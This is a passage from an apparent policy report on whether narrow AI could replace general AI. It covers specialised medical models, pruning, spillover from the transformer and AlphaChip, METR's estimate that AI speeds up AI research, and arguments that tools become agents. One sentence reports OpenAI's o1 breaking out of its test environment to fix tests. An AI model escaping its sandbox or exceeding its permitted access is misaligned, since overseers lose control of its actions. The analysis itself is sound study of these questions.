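| Medical exam questions | 86.2 | 74.9 | 93.9 |
| Expert-level written questions | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 |

MedGemma had trained on images from the same sources as the images in the retina and tissue tests, so its lead might shrink at a new hospital. The chest X-ray result is more convincing because those images came from a source that was not in its training data. MedGemma is not narrow, since its developers deliberately preserved Gemma 3's general abilities. But Sellergren and colleagues note that a classifier built for one kind of image might do better still, and such a classifier would be narrow AI in the strict sense.

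*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a disputed study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, in which three general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature. The general models did better on two standard tests, though they may have seen the answers in training. They also did better on 100 real clinical questions, as rated by 12 physicians. The company behind OpenEvidence alleged serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest, and called for a retraction. Oermann stood by the study.

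*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points. However, OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted finished. On questions from an outside test, OpenEvidence's advantage in accuracy fell to 14 points.

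The two studies may disagree partly because their questions came from different tools. Oermann's team took its questions from a version of ChatGPT for institutions, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. People may use the two tools for different purposes, so each study may have favoured the tool that supplied its questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up things like drug doses and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

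### Learning a narrow skill from broad data

Most of the specialised language models above began as general-purpose ones. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigates whether developers could make strong narrow systems without starting from a general model. Tegmark also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

They trained small networks on an artificial puzzle. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s, beginning with four switches. Each switch points to its own set of four digits later in the string. If only one switch is on, the network must work out whether that switch's set contains an odd or even number of 1s. If all four are on, it must do this for all 16 digits together.

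The hard task can be built from the easy ones. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the answers for the four sets, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. The answer for all 16 digits is:

y = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) mod 2

"Mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two. If the four sets contain 3, 2, 1 and 1 ones, the four answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1. They add up to 3, so y is 1 and the total is odd.

None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included the four easy tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples. A network can solve the easy tasks in an early layer and combine the answers in a later one. Without the easy tasks, it has to discover the whole pattern at once, because a network that tracks only 15 of the 16 digits does no better than guessing.

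The experiment shows how transfer can make a narrow skill learnable, but the broader data contained only the parts of that skill. By the same logic, a theorem prover might need training on exercises in logic and arithmetic, but not on recipes or Roman history. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

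Many valuable skills, though, depend on abilities that nobody can fully list. Diagnosing a patient draws on anatomy, statistics and an understanding of why someone might play down a symptom. Training on broad data may work so well partly because it teaches skills that no developer would have thought to include.

### Cutting a general model down

Developers could instead train a general-purpose model and remove what they don't need. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to a chosen task, deleted the least useful ones, and trained the rest a little more. They compared this with distillation, in which a new, smaller network learns to copy a larger one's outputs.

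Pruning was the more efficient way to make a small model. In a test on recognising handwritten even digits, it generally needed fewer neurons or fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. It was also more efficient when the team cut down Llama 3.2 1B, a small general-purpose language model, to predict Python code.

A small model may still have skills that its developers meant to remove. In networks that had learned two versions of the puzzle, the team pruned everything they could without losing the first. A little further training often brought back some ability at the second, because the same neurons were involved in both. The team then tried adding a penalty during training:

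total penalty = error on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the sizes of the neurons' weights)

The number λ sets how large the penalty is for keeping a neuron active. Neurons that don't help with the wanted task add to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks them towards zero. After this treatment, the team could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

With Llama, however, deleting parts at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. Its ability with Python was apparently spread throughout the network. The team did not test what else the pruned Llama could do, so the model may have kept many other abilities.

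Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow AI depend partly on what general intelligence is. If a general-purpose model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to extract the ones they want. If it relies on one unified method, a narrow model may struggle to match it at anything difficult. Separate skills could be spread across the same neurons, so the random deletions don't establish the unified view, though they might seem to favour it.

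Pruning and distillation both require a larger model to start from. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let developers keep using existing general-purpose models for this, but a ban on possessing those models would not.

### Removing one skill

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its general-purpose model Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

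Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one. Moonshot reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of the remaining gain probably came from better programming and more persistence on long tasks, which help with hacking even if no example mentions it.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Removing material at that stage would not erase what the base had already learned, so filtering the data from the beginning might work better. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot also said it would publish the weights, and anyone who has them can try to train the hacking ability back in.

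The result suggests that a general-purpose model is unlikely to become narrow just by leaving a few subjects out of its training. Transfer makes such models good at tasks they have barely practised, including some their developers would rather they could not do.

### Where a narrow-only policy would cost most

Allowing only narrow AI would sacrifice little capability in tasks that mainly involve making predictions from plentiful measurements. Predicting protein structure and forecasting weather are the best examples, and interpreting many kinds of medical images is probably another. A general-purpose model could help a biologist decide which proteins to study, but AlphaFold could still predict their shapes without it.

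Little would also be lost by using specialised systems for repetitive sorting jobs, such as classifying headlines or directing patients' requests, as long as somebody had labelled enough examples. Small models already do some of this work better than large ones, though they would need retraining when the rules or the documents changed.

Mathematics and programming would lose much more. The gap between 93 and 670 Putnam problems somewhat exaggerates the loss, because far more money has gone into general-purpose models, and specialised provers would improve if that money moved to them. But human-written proofs would still be scarce, and coding models would still need ordinary language to understand what people want.

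The greatest loss would be in work that combines many subjects and has no agreed measure of success, such as diagnosing a puzzling illness or planning a research programme. Developers cannot easily train a narrow system for a job whose parts they cannot list.

How much would be lost under the policy also depends on whether it treats a fine-tuned general-purpose model as narrow. If it does, medicine and programming would keep most of their best specialised tools, and developers would have a reason to keep building stronger general-purpose models to fine-tune. If not, the policy would rule out MedGemma and Nvidia's contest-winning system, and probably OpenEvidence.

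## How work on narrow AI feeds general AI

Spillover is progress in general AI that comes from work on narrow AI. Enough spillover would gradually weaken a ban that exempts narrow AI, because the exempt research would keep making the banned models easier to build.

Narrow AI work is most likely to advance general AI when it involves algorithms, chips, faster software, or AI that does AI research. A case counts as spillover only if the work was narrow and general AI gained something from it that it would not have had anyway. Of the best-known examples, only the transformer comes close to meeting both conditions.

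### Algorithms from translation and games

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. The usual language networks at the time, called LSTMs, processed a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer compares every word directly with the others, using a mechanism called attention. In "she rowed to the bank", it can use "rowed" to identify "bank" as a riverbank. It also doesn't have to finish one word before starting the next, so chips can process a whole passage at once during training.

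Attention also came from translation research, where Bengio and two colleagues introduced it in 2014. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer in 2018, and the T in GPT stands for "transformer".

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much computation the transformer saves. Comparing 103 transformers with 127 other language models, it found that using a transformer typically lowered the part of the error that training can remove by 4.6%. Reaching the same error with an older design would take about 7.2 times as much computation, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7. Scher and colleagues cite the 7.2-fold figure as a reason to restrict research, since one invention produced around two years of ordinary progress with little warning.

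The saving seems to grow with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers and LSTMs. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend held up to the scale of 2023 training runs, the saving would be about 350-fold. The networks tested had fewer than 30 million weights, so this is a long extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to small errors in the trend.

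Today's general-purpose models descend from this work on translation, but it's less clear that they depended on it. The attention mechanism already existed, and other researchers might have built something similar while working directly on general language models. The transformer's inventors also tested it on English grammar, so they evidently hoped it would be useful beyond translation. Still, if a ban on general AI had exempted narrow work in 2017, their project would probably have qualified.

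Translation research also contributed to the "mixture of experts" design, which many leading language models now use. The translation network that Drexler cited, which sent sentence fragments to different specialist subnetworks, was an early large example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, based on other studies, that the design roughly halves the compute needed. But translation is unusually close to general language modelling, because both involve learning from text on every subject. It is harder to name a protein or weather model whose design language models later adopted.

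Games are a weaker case. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Games suit this method because a program can play millions of times and the score is unambiguous. The practice needed to reach a given standard on Atari games and simulated robots halved every 5 to 18 months, according to research that Ho and colleagues review.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also learn by reinforcement, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to these models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, although reasoning models cost much more to run. The research group Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in performance and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models.

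One link between narrow and general AI is PPO, a training method that OpenAI published in 2017 and tested on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to train language models on people's ratings, and DeepSeek used a variant to train its R1 model. But PPO was a general method from the start, and the games were a convenient test. DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that made AlphaGo strong and reported that it did not work well for R1. General AI has probably gained something from research on games, but nobody has measured how much, and researchers might have developed the same methods without trying to build champion players.

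### Chips

Google's AlphaChip is narrow under any of the five tests. It arranges the large blocks on a computer chip, such as memory arrays. Their positions affect wire length, and so the chip's speed and power use. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time on a grid. Other software then positions the small components and scores the whole layout for wire length, density and congestion, and AlphaChip learns from the score.

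Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its TPUs, the chips on which it trains Gemini. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who all worked on AlphaChip, report in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that one TPU used ten of its layouts, the next used 15, and the one after that, Trillium, used 25. They say AlphaChip beat human experts by a wider margin each time.

Other chip researchers doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared it with human designers and with simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps the changes that help, and some that make the layout worse so that it doesn't get stuck.

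Goldie and colleagues objected to the critics' original experiments. They said the critics had not let AlphaChip practise on other chips first, and compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They also said the critics had used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped some training runs too early, and tested on outdated chip designs.

Cheng and colleagues have since repeated the work with a version of AlphaChip that Google had already trained. They doubled the number of training rounds, used about ten times as many processes, and added more modern designs. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with far less computing power. The critics say that, as of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code needed to reproduce its original result.

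Google's side has evidence too. The journal *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated the complaints and upheld the paper. Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, not counting ties. Licensing terms prevent them from publishing the comparison, so outsiders cannot check it.

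The amount of spillover depends on which layouts Google would have used otherwise. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would never put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar product just to make a research paper look good. This is good evidence that the layouts were at least adequate, but it doesn't show that they were better than the best alternative. If the critics are right, Google could have done as well with conventional software, and AlphaChip contributed almost nothing to general AI. If Google is right, there was some spillover, but we can't tell from the number of layouts how much it reduced the cost of training Gemini.

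### Faster software

Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 2022, DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, a specialised network that searches for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications with the method taught in school and 49 with a method from 1969. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but this method works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1, which is little use for training a language model. AlphaTensor also found methods tuned to particular AI chips.

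The savings Google has reported in its own operations come from a later system, AlphaEvolve. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also found a better way to divide up large matrices in a program used to train Gemini, which made that program 23% faster.

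The second result was less important than it sounds. Google DeepMind reported that it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the program had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, ordinary progress in algorithms saves another 1% every three or four days. Even so, a small saving can be worth a great deal of money to Google, and AlphaEvolve could find many such savings.

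These savings are well documented, but they are not spillover from narrow AI, because AlphaEvolve runs on general-purpose language models. A programmer gives it instructions, some initial code and a second program that scores the results. The models suggest changes, the scoring program tests them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaTensor needed its own specialised training, whereas AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini's existing programming ability. A ban that removed general-purpose models would therefore remove AlphaEvolve too.

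AlphaEvolve also helps with specialised work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using it to find new mathematical constructions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

### AI that does AI research

Coding systems could speed up AI research far more than AlphaChip or AlphaTensor, but they are the hardest to classify as narrow or general.

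The best evidence of how much they help comes from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The assessment estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

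The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the models Anthropic has released could instead fit a single jump with otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are added.

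Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models.

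If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from using more computation and from finding better algorithms. Let c be the growth rate of computation and a the rate at which algorithms improve, both on a logarithmic scale. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total requires a new rate of algorithmic improvement, a′:

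a′ + c = 2 × (a + c), so a′ / a = 2 + c / a

If computation and algorithms had contributed equally, c / a is 1 and algorithms must now improve three times as fast as before. If computation had contributed half as much as algorithms, c / a is 0.5 and algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for some doubt about the size of the acceleration.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To discover things two to three times as fast with the same computing power, researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. She raises this to around ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits her figure,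 but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, instead based his estimate on the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

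Anthropic's coding systems are general-purpose models, so all of this is evidence that general AI speeds up work on general AI. It matters for narrow AI mainly because an exemption based on declared purpose would also cover these systems, which are the strongest documented accelerator of AI research. No one knows whether a truly narrow program could do nearly as much. The hypothetical search program from the discussion of proposed bans would have to find good training methods without being able to read a research paper or decide which question to ask next.

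Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use, but they wrote in 2025 that a halt had to come before anyone trained AI that could substantially automate AI development. After that, they argued, governments would also need to control how people run models, which would require more invasive measures. If METR is even roughly right, the best models of late 2026 are at or near that point, so a ban modelled on Scher and colleagues' draft would now have to restrict what people do with existing general-purpose models, regardless of how it treated narrow ones.

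### How much spillover would matter

The threefold annual fall that Scher and colleagues use comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula for a model's error at predicting text:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. To account for better algorithms, they treated each weight and each word of training text as more effective every year, and estimated the yearly increase that best fit the results. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so they could convert that increase into a reduction in computation. The computation needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. Scher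 and colleagues round this to three.

Suppose a ban stops research on general AI but permits narrow research, and this preserves a share s of the usual progress. After t years, the computation needed for a given capability will have fallen by a factor of:

3^(s × t)

If s is 0, algorithms for general AI stop improving. If s is 1, they improve as fast as if there were no ban. The table applies the formula to the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

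| Share of progress preserved (s) | Fall in computation needed after 10 years | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match, in today's terms | Years until it could match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 42 |
| 1/3 | 39-fold | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 |
| 1 | 59,049-fold | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 |

The top of Aguirre's range for leading models of early 2025 was 10²⁶ FLOP. Without any adjustment, the ceiling would keep newly trained models below that level for four decades if s were 0.1, but for only about 13 years if s were one third, which is a problem for an agreement that may have to last much longer. Governments could lower the ceiling as algorithms improved, but each reduction would apply to more narrow systems. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued at its full rate, and that governments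 might not be able to monitor them.

Nobody has measured s, but the transformer gives some idea of how large it could be. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer accounts for about 20% of the progress in algorithms over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured to the change from LSTMs to transformers. Crediting all of this to narrow work would put s at 0.2 or more on the first estimate and above 0.7 on the second. Both figures are probably too high for narrow research under a ban. Someone might have found the transformer without narrow work, and Google's researchers, counted here as a narrow group, were free to pursue their ideas beyond narrow uses.

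The formula also spreads spillover too evenly over time. Spillover might be close to zero for nine years, and then a single paper might bring a sevenfold saving. The starting rate is uncertain too. With s at one third, the ends of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval give a ten-year fall of about 7-fold or 470-fold, instead of 39-fold. Their method leaves out improvements made after the main training run, including those behind reasoning models. If existing general-purpose models helped researchers on narrow AI work twice as fast, and spillover doubled as a result, the 39-fold fall would become about 1,500-fold.

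Gundlach and colleagues accounted for an improvement of about 3,400-fold in language-model training between 2012 and 2023. Most of it came from two changes that help more in larger runs: the transformer, and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text. Much of that progress would not have appeared without growing computing budgets. They conclude that limits on computation, including legal ones, could substantially slow progress in algorithms. A cap on the size of training runs could therefore reduce the threefold rate itself, whatever the value of s.

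Inspectors could at least watch for spillover after a ban began. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress by finding models that match the capability of earlier ones with less computation than any before them. The same method could show whether permitted models were becoming more capable for their size, but it would detect a new algorithm only after someone had used it.

### Reasons to expect little spillover

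Much narrow work needs no new methods. A hospital training an image classifier on its own scans can use a standard network, and so can a weather service adding another year of records. This improves the product without teaching anyone how to build a better language model. The draft by Scher and colleagues takes advantage of this by having inspectors check that developers in monitored runs used only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. Inspectors would treat a new algorithm as evidence of forbidden research.

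An approved list would keep s low, but it would also hold back narrow AI. AlphaFold 2 succeeded partly because DeepMind designed a new kind of network for it, and a future system like it might be limited to network designs already on the list.

Supporters of an exemption can also point out that methods often pass from general AI to narrow AI. AlphaFold 2's network uses attention, MedGemma started as a general-purpose model, and AlphaEvolve applies Gemini's knowledge to specialised problems. If most shared methods come from well-funded research on general AI, narrow groups would have less to pass back once that research stopped. This is plausible, but these cases only show that narrow AI benefits from general AI, not how much narrow groups would invent by themselves. Attention itself came from work on translation, a narrow task.

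It also helps that better algorithms account for only part of the recent improvement in language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that they produced 5–40% of it, and that larger models and more training data produced the rest. A limit on training runs would stop most of that growth in models and data even if some spillover from narrow AI continued. Combining smaller algorithmic improvements also saves less than expected. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, including the transformer, the total saving in small models was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

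But an important discovery can look minor in small experiments. If the transformer's advantage grows from 8 times to hundreds of times, an inspector who saw it only in a small translation system could easily have underestimated it. Its inventors could have made the same mistake and published the design in good faith.

Governments could also restrict general methods and leave specialised ones alone. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research that worries them, which would make violations easier to detect. Restricting only general methods would work well for a new way to represent the atoms in a protein, which has no obvious use in a language model, but badly for a better way to process long sequences, since genomes, sentences and computer programs are all long sequences. A rule strict enough to stop the transformer would have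 forbidden a translation team to improve how its network processed sentences.

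## Whether promoting narrow AI could replace a ban

Promoting narrow AI could replace a ban only if developers with good reasons to build specialised systems stopped building general ones, or at least slowed down a lot. So far they have mostly built both. Each laboratory that switched to narrow AI would be a gain for people who think AGI is a badly chosen goal, but a much smaller one for people who think AGI could kill everyone, because a single laboratory that carried on might be enough to cause that.

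### AGI as a badly chosen goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes six ways in which pursuing AGI leads researchers astray. The most relevant to narrow AI is "generality debt", which resembles the technical debt programmers create when they take a shortcut that somebody will have to fix later. Developers create generality debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. For example, a council might buy a chatbot to "help residents" without deciding whether it should advise them on benefits or how many errors are acceptable.

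Vague goals also make bad science easier. If researchers set out to show that a system can translate contracts, it will be clear if they fail, but if they set out to show progress towards AGI, they can decide afterwards what counts as progress.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also worry that goals are chosen because of money or luck instead of merit. Their example is that the field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, an older kind of AI. This is a good argument for variety but a weak one for narrow AI, since today's general-purpose models are built on neural networks. They want goals to be specific and varied, more people to have a say in choosing them, and computing power to be divided more evenly.

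They consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition, such as a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. They answer that people who adopt AGI as a goal usually do so because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the word encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it. They admit they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids these problems.

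Their advice about goals has held up better than any hope that following it would lead researchers to narrow AI. A mathematician with a very specific goal, such as proving one theorem, now has good reason to use a general-purpose model and to want a better one.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, are more concerned with safety. Engineers can test a system built for a specific application against the requirements of that application. In an abstract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI. They therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

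Gebru and Torres's paper also traces the goal of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. Even if this history is right, it doesn't show whether a general system would be useful or dangerous. The argument about testing doesn't depend on this history. It could also support a ban, since a regulator who accepted it would have no basis for approving any general system, but Gebru and Torres address researchers rather than regulators.

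Persuading researchers may not be enough. Margaret Mitchell, one of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors, says in Tech Policy Press's *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that AGI works as a narrative that lets people put their own interests first. If she is right, companies that benefit from the narrative have little reason to give it up just because scientists find it vague.

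### A rule for the police

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) turns the preference for specialised systems into a rule an organisation could follow. A police force should choose a narrow tool if one can solve its problem and the force has the data, methods and expertise to build it. If the force chooses general-purpose AI instead, it should record why nothing narrower would do.

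Their reason is that building a narrow tool makes developers do much of the safety work. To train a system that matches faces, they have to define a correct match and collect labelled examples. They can then measure how often it fails and whether it fails more often for one ethnic group than another. A police force that asks a chatbot to summarise witness statements can skip all of this. There is no single correct summary, and a summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true.

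Having an officer check the summary doesn't solve the problem. To notice an omission, the officer has to read the statements, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save, so a proper check reduces the saving.

Relins and Birks classify a product as narrow or general by its underlying model, so one built on a general-purpose model counts as general however narrow it looks. They acknowledge that narrow tools can be harmful, citing research on such tools in criminal justice. They also expect that building a narrow tool will often be impossible or too expensive.

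Besides preferring narrow tools, they want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for police work and have enough findings to describe how it behaves there. The pause would cover only one public service and would not stop anyone from building a model. But it suggests that even people with a detailed case for narrow tools doubt that a preference for them will hold when general ones are convenient.

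### Why tools tend to become agents

Whether developers would follow such advice depends partly on what customers want. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about AI risk in the early 2010s, used Google Maps as his model of a safe tool. It calculates the best routes and shows them to the driver, whereas an agent would also drive the route it chose. He thought AGI could work like Google Maps and would be far safer that way.

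Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that such tools would lose out to agents. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate. If a person spends h minutes on each job and the AI originally spent m minutes, then after the AI becomes s times faster, the job takes:

time = h + m / s

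As AI improves, keeping a person in charge slows a company down more, relative to letting the AI work alone. Suppose an AI takes 54 minutes to do a job and a person takes 6 minutes to approve the result. Removing the person would save a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes about 6.5 minutes, and more than 90% of that is the person's approval. Removing the person would then make the process about 12 times faster.

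People may also become worse at supervising. Branwen describes a form of chess in which people play with computer help. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, decided more and more games.

Branwen's other argument is that agents learn better. A passive system learns from whatever data it gets, while an agent can choose the experiments that would teach it most. In statistics, choosing observations well can beat dividing effort evenly by 50% or more. He adds that an agent can always do what a tool does by choosing not to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

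This second argument is less worrying than it sounds, because Branwen defines "action" so broadly that it includes attention, which selects the information a network focuses on. AlphaFold 2 uses attention but only predicts the shapes of proteins. Language models also get much of their ability from predicting fixed text, without acting on anything. A system can therefore become very capable with little of the agency that people fear.

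The economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, notes that laboratories are trying to make AI act as an agent because their users want it and it makes business sense. It also says that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like anyway. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model breaking out of its test environment to fix tests that did not work.

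The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers promoting language models as tools while restricting agents. It warns that capable planning tools would make agents more dangerous once somebody built them. It also raises the alternative of developing agents faster and planning tools more slowly, so that agents arrive when there is less planning ability for them to use. Developers have since built general-purpose models that serve as both, so it is too late to choose which comes first.

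None of this shows that narrow AI has to become general. Self-driving cars are narrow agents, and so is the software that Isomorphic Labs uses to design drugs. Branwen's argument is therefore a problem mainly for people who want AI to stay passive. They would probably need rules to keep it that way.

### Selling one model many times

A different commercial pressure pushes companies towards general-purpose models. As Relins and Birks point out, once such a model exists, adding another use takes about as much work as writing a prompt. Each new narrow tool needs its own data, method and engineers.

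Customers who want a specialised model can get one from a general-purpose developer. In *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes a service that trains Microsoft's models further on the steps a customer's agents take at work, so that each customer gets its own version. He says that a version for Excel matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and is up to ten times as efficient. According to a footnote in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the tenfold figure is a projection based largely on prices.

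A policy that simply encourages specialised products would also help fund general AI if those products are built on general-purpose models. When a bank buys a fine-tuned model for checking loan applications, part of its money helps the seller recover the cost of the underlying general-purpose model and train the next one. Demand for narrow products would draw money away from general AI only if customers bought systems that don't depend on it.

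### What Microsoft has built since 2025

Suleyman is a useful test of whether a company would redirect itself toward narrow AI, because he has already described much of that alternative. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposed advanced AI that would tend to be "domain specific", with limits on its autonomy. He wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could keep control of an AI that keeps improving itself. He thought a set of superintelligent systems for separate domains would be easier to contain.

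He rejected the idea of a race to AGI. Fortune (2025) described his "humanist" label as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described Microsoft as trying to catch up in that race after renegotiating its deal with OpenAI.

His own examples went beyond narrow AI. One was a very general product, an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, get things done and cope with daily life. Another was medicine, where he said a Microsoft system had diagnosed 85% of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* explains that the system combines several AI models, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. It was specialised software for coordinating general-purpose models, so a ban that removed those models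 would have removed it too.

The table shows some of what Microsoft announced over the following year.

| Date | Model | What it does | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turns speech into text in 43 languages | Narrow |
| June 2026 | MAI-Voice-2 | Turns text into speech | Narrow |
| June 2026 | MAI-Image-2.5 | Makes and edits images on any subject | Narrow output, broad content |
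| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasons about mathematics, software and other problems | Broad |
| June 2026 | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Writes software as an agent | Broad |
| June 2026 (planned) | Model with the Mayo Clinic | Clinical reasoning across medicine | One field, but very broad within it |
| October 2026 | MAI-Base-2 | Serves as a base for later models | Broad |
| November 2026 | MAI Code 2 | Writes software | Broad |

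Microsoft built narrow systems, and Suleyman calls its transcription model the best in the world. But he also calls MAI-Thinking-1 the company's flagship, and in his June keynote he cited that model's score on a mathematics contest as evidence of "general-purpose reasoning abilities".

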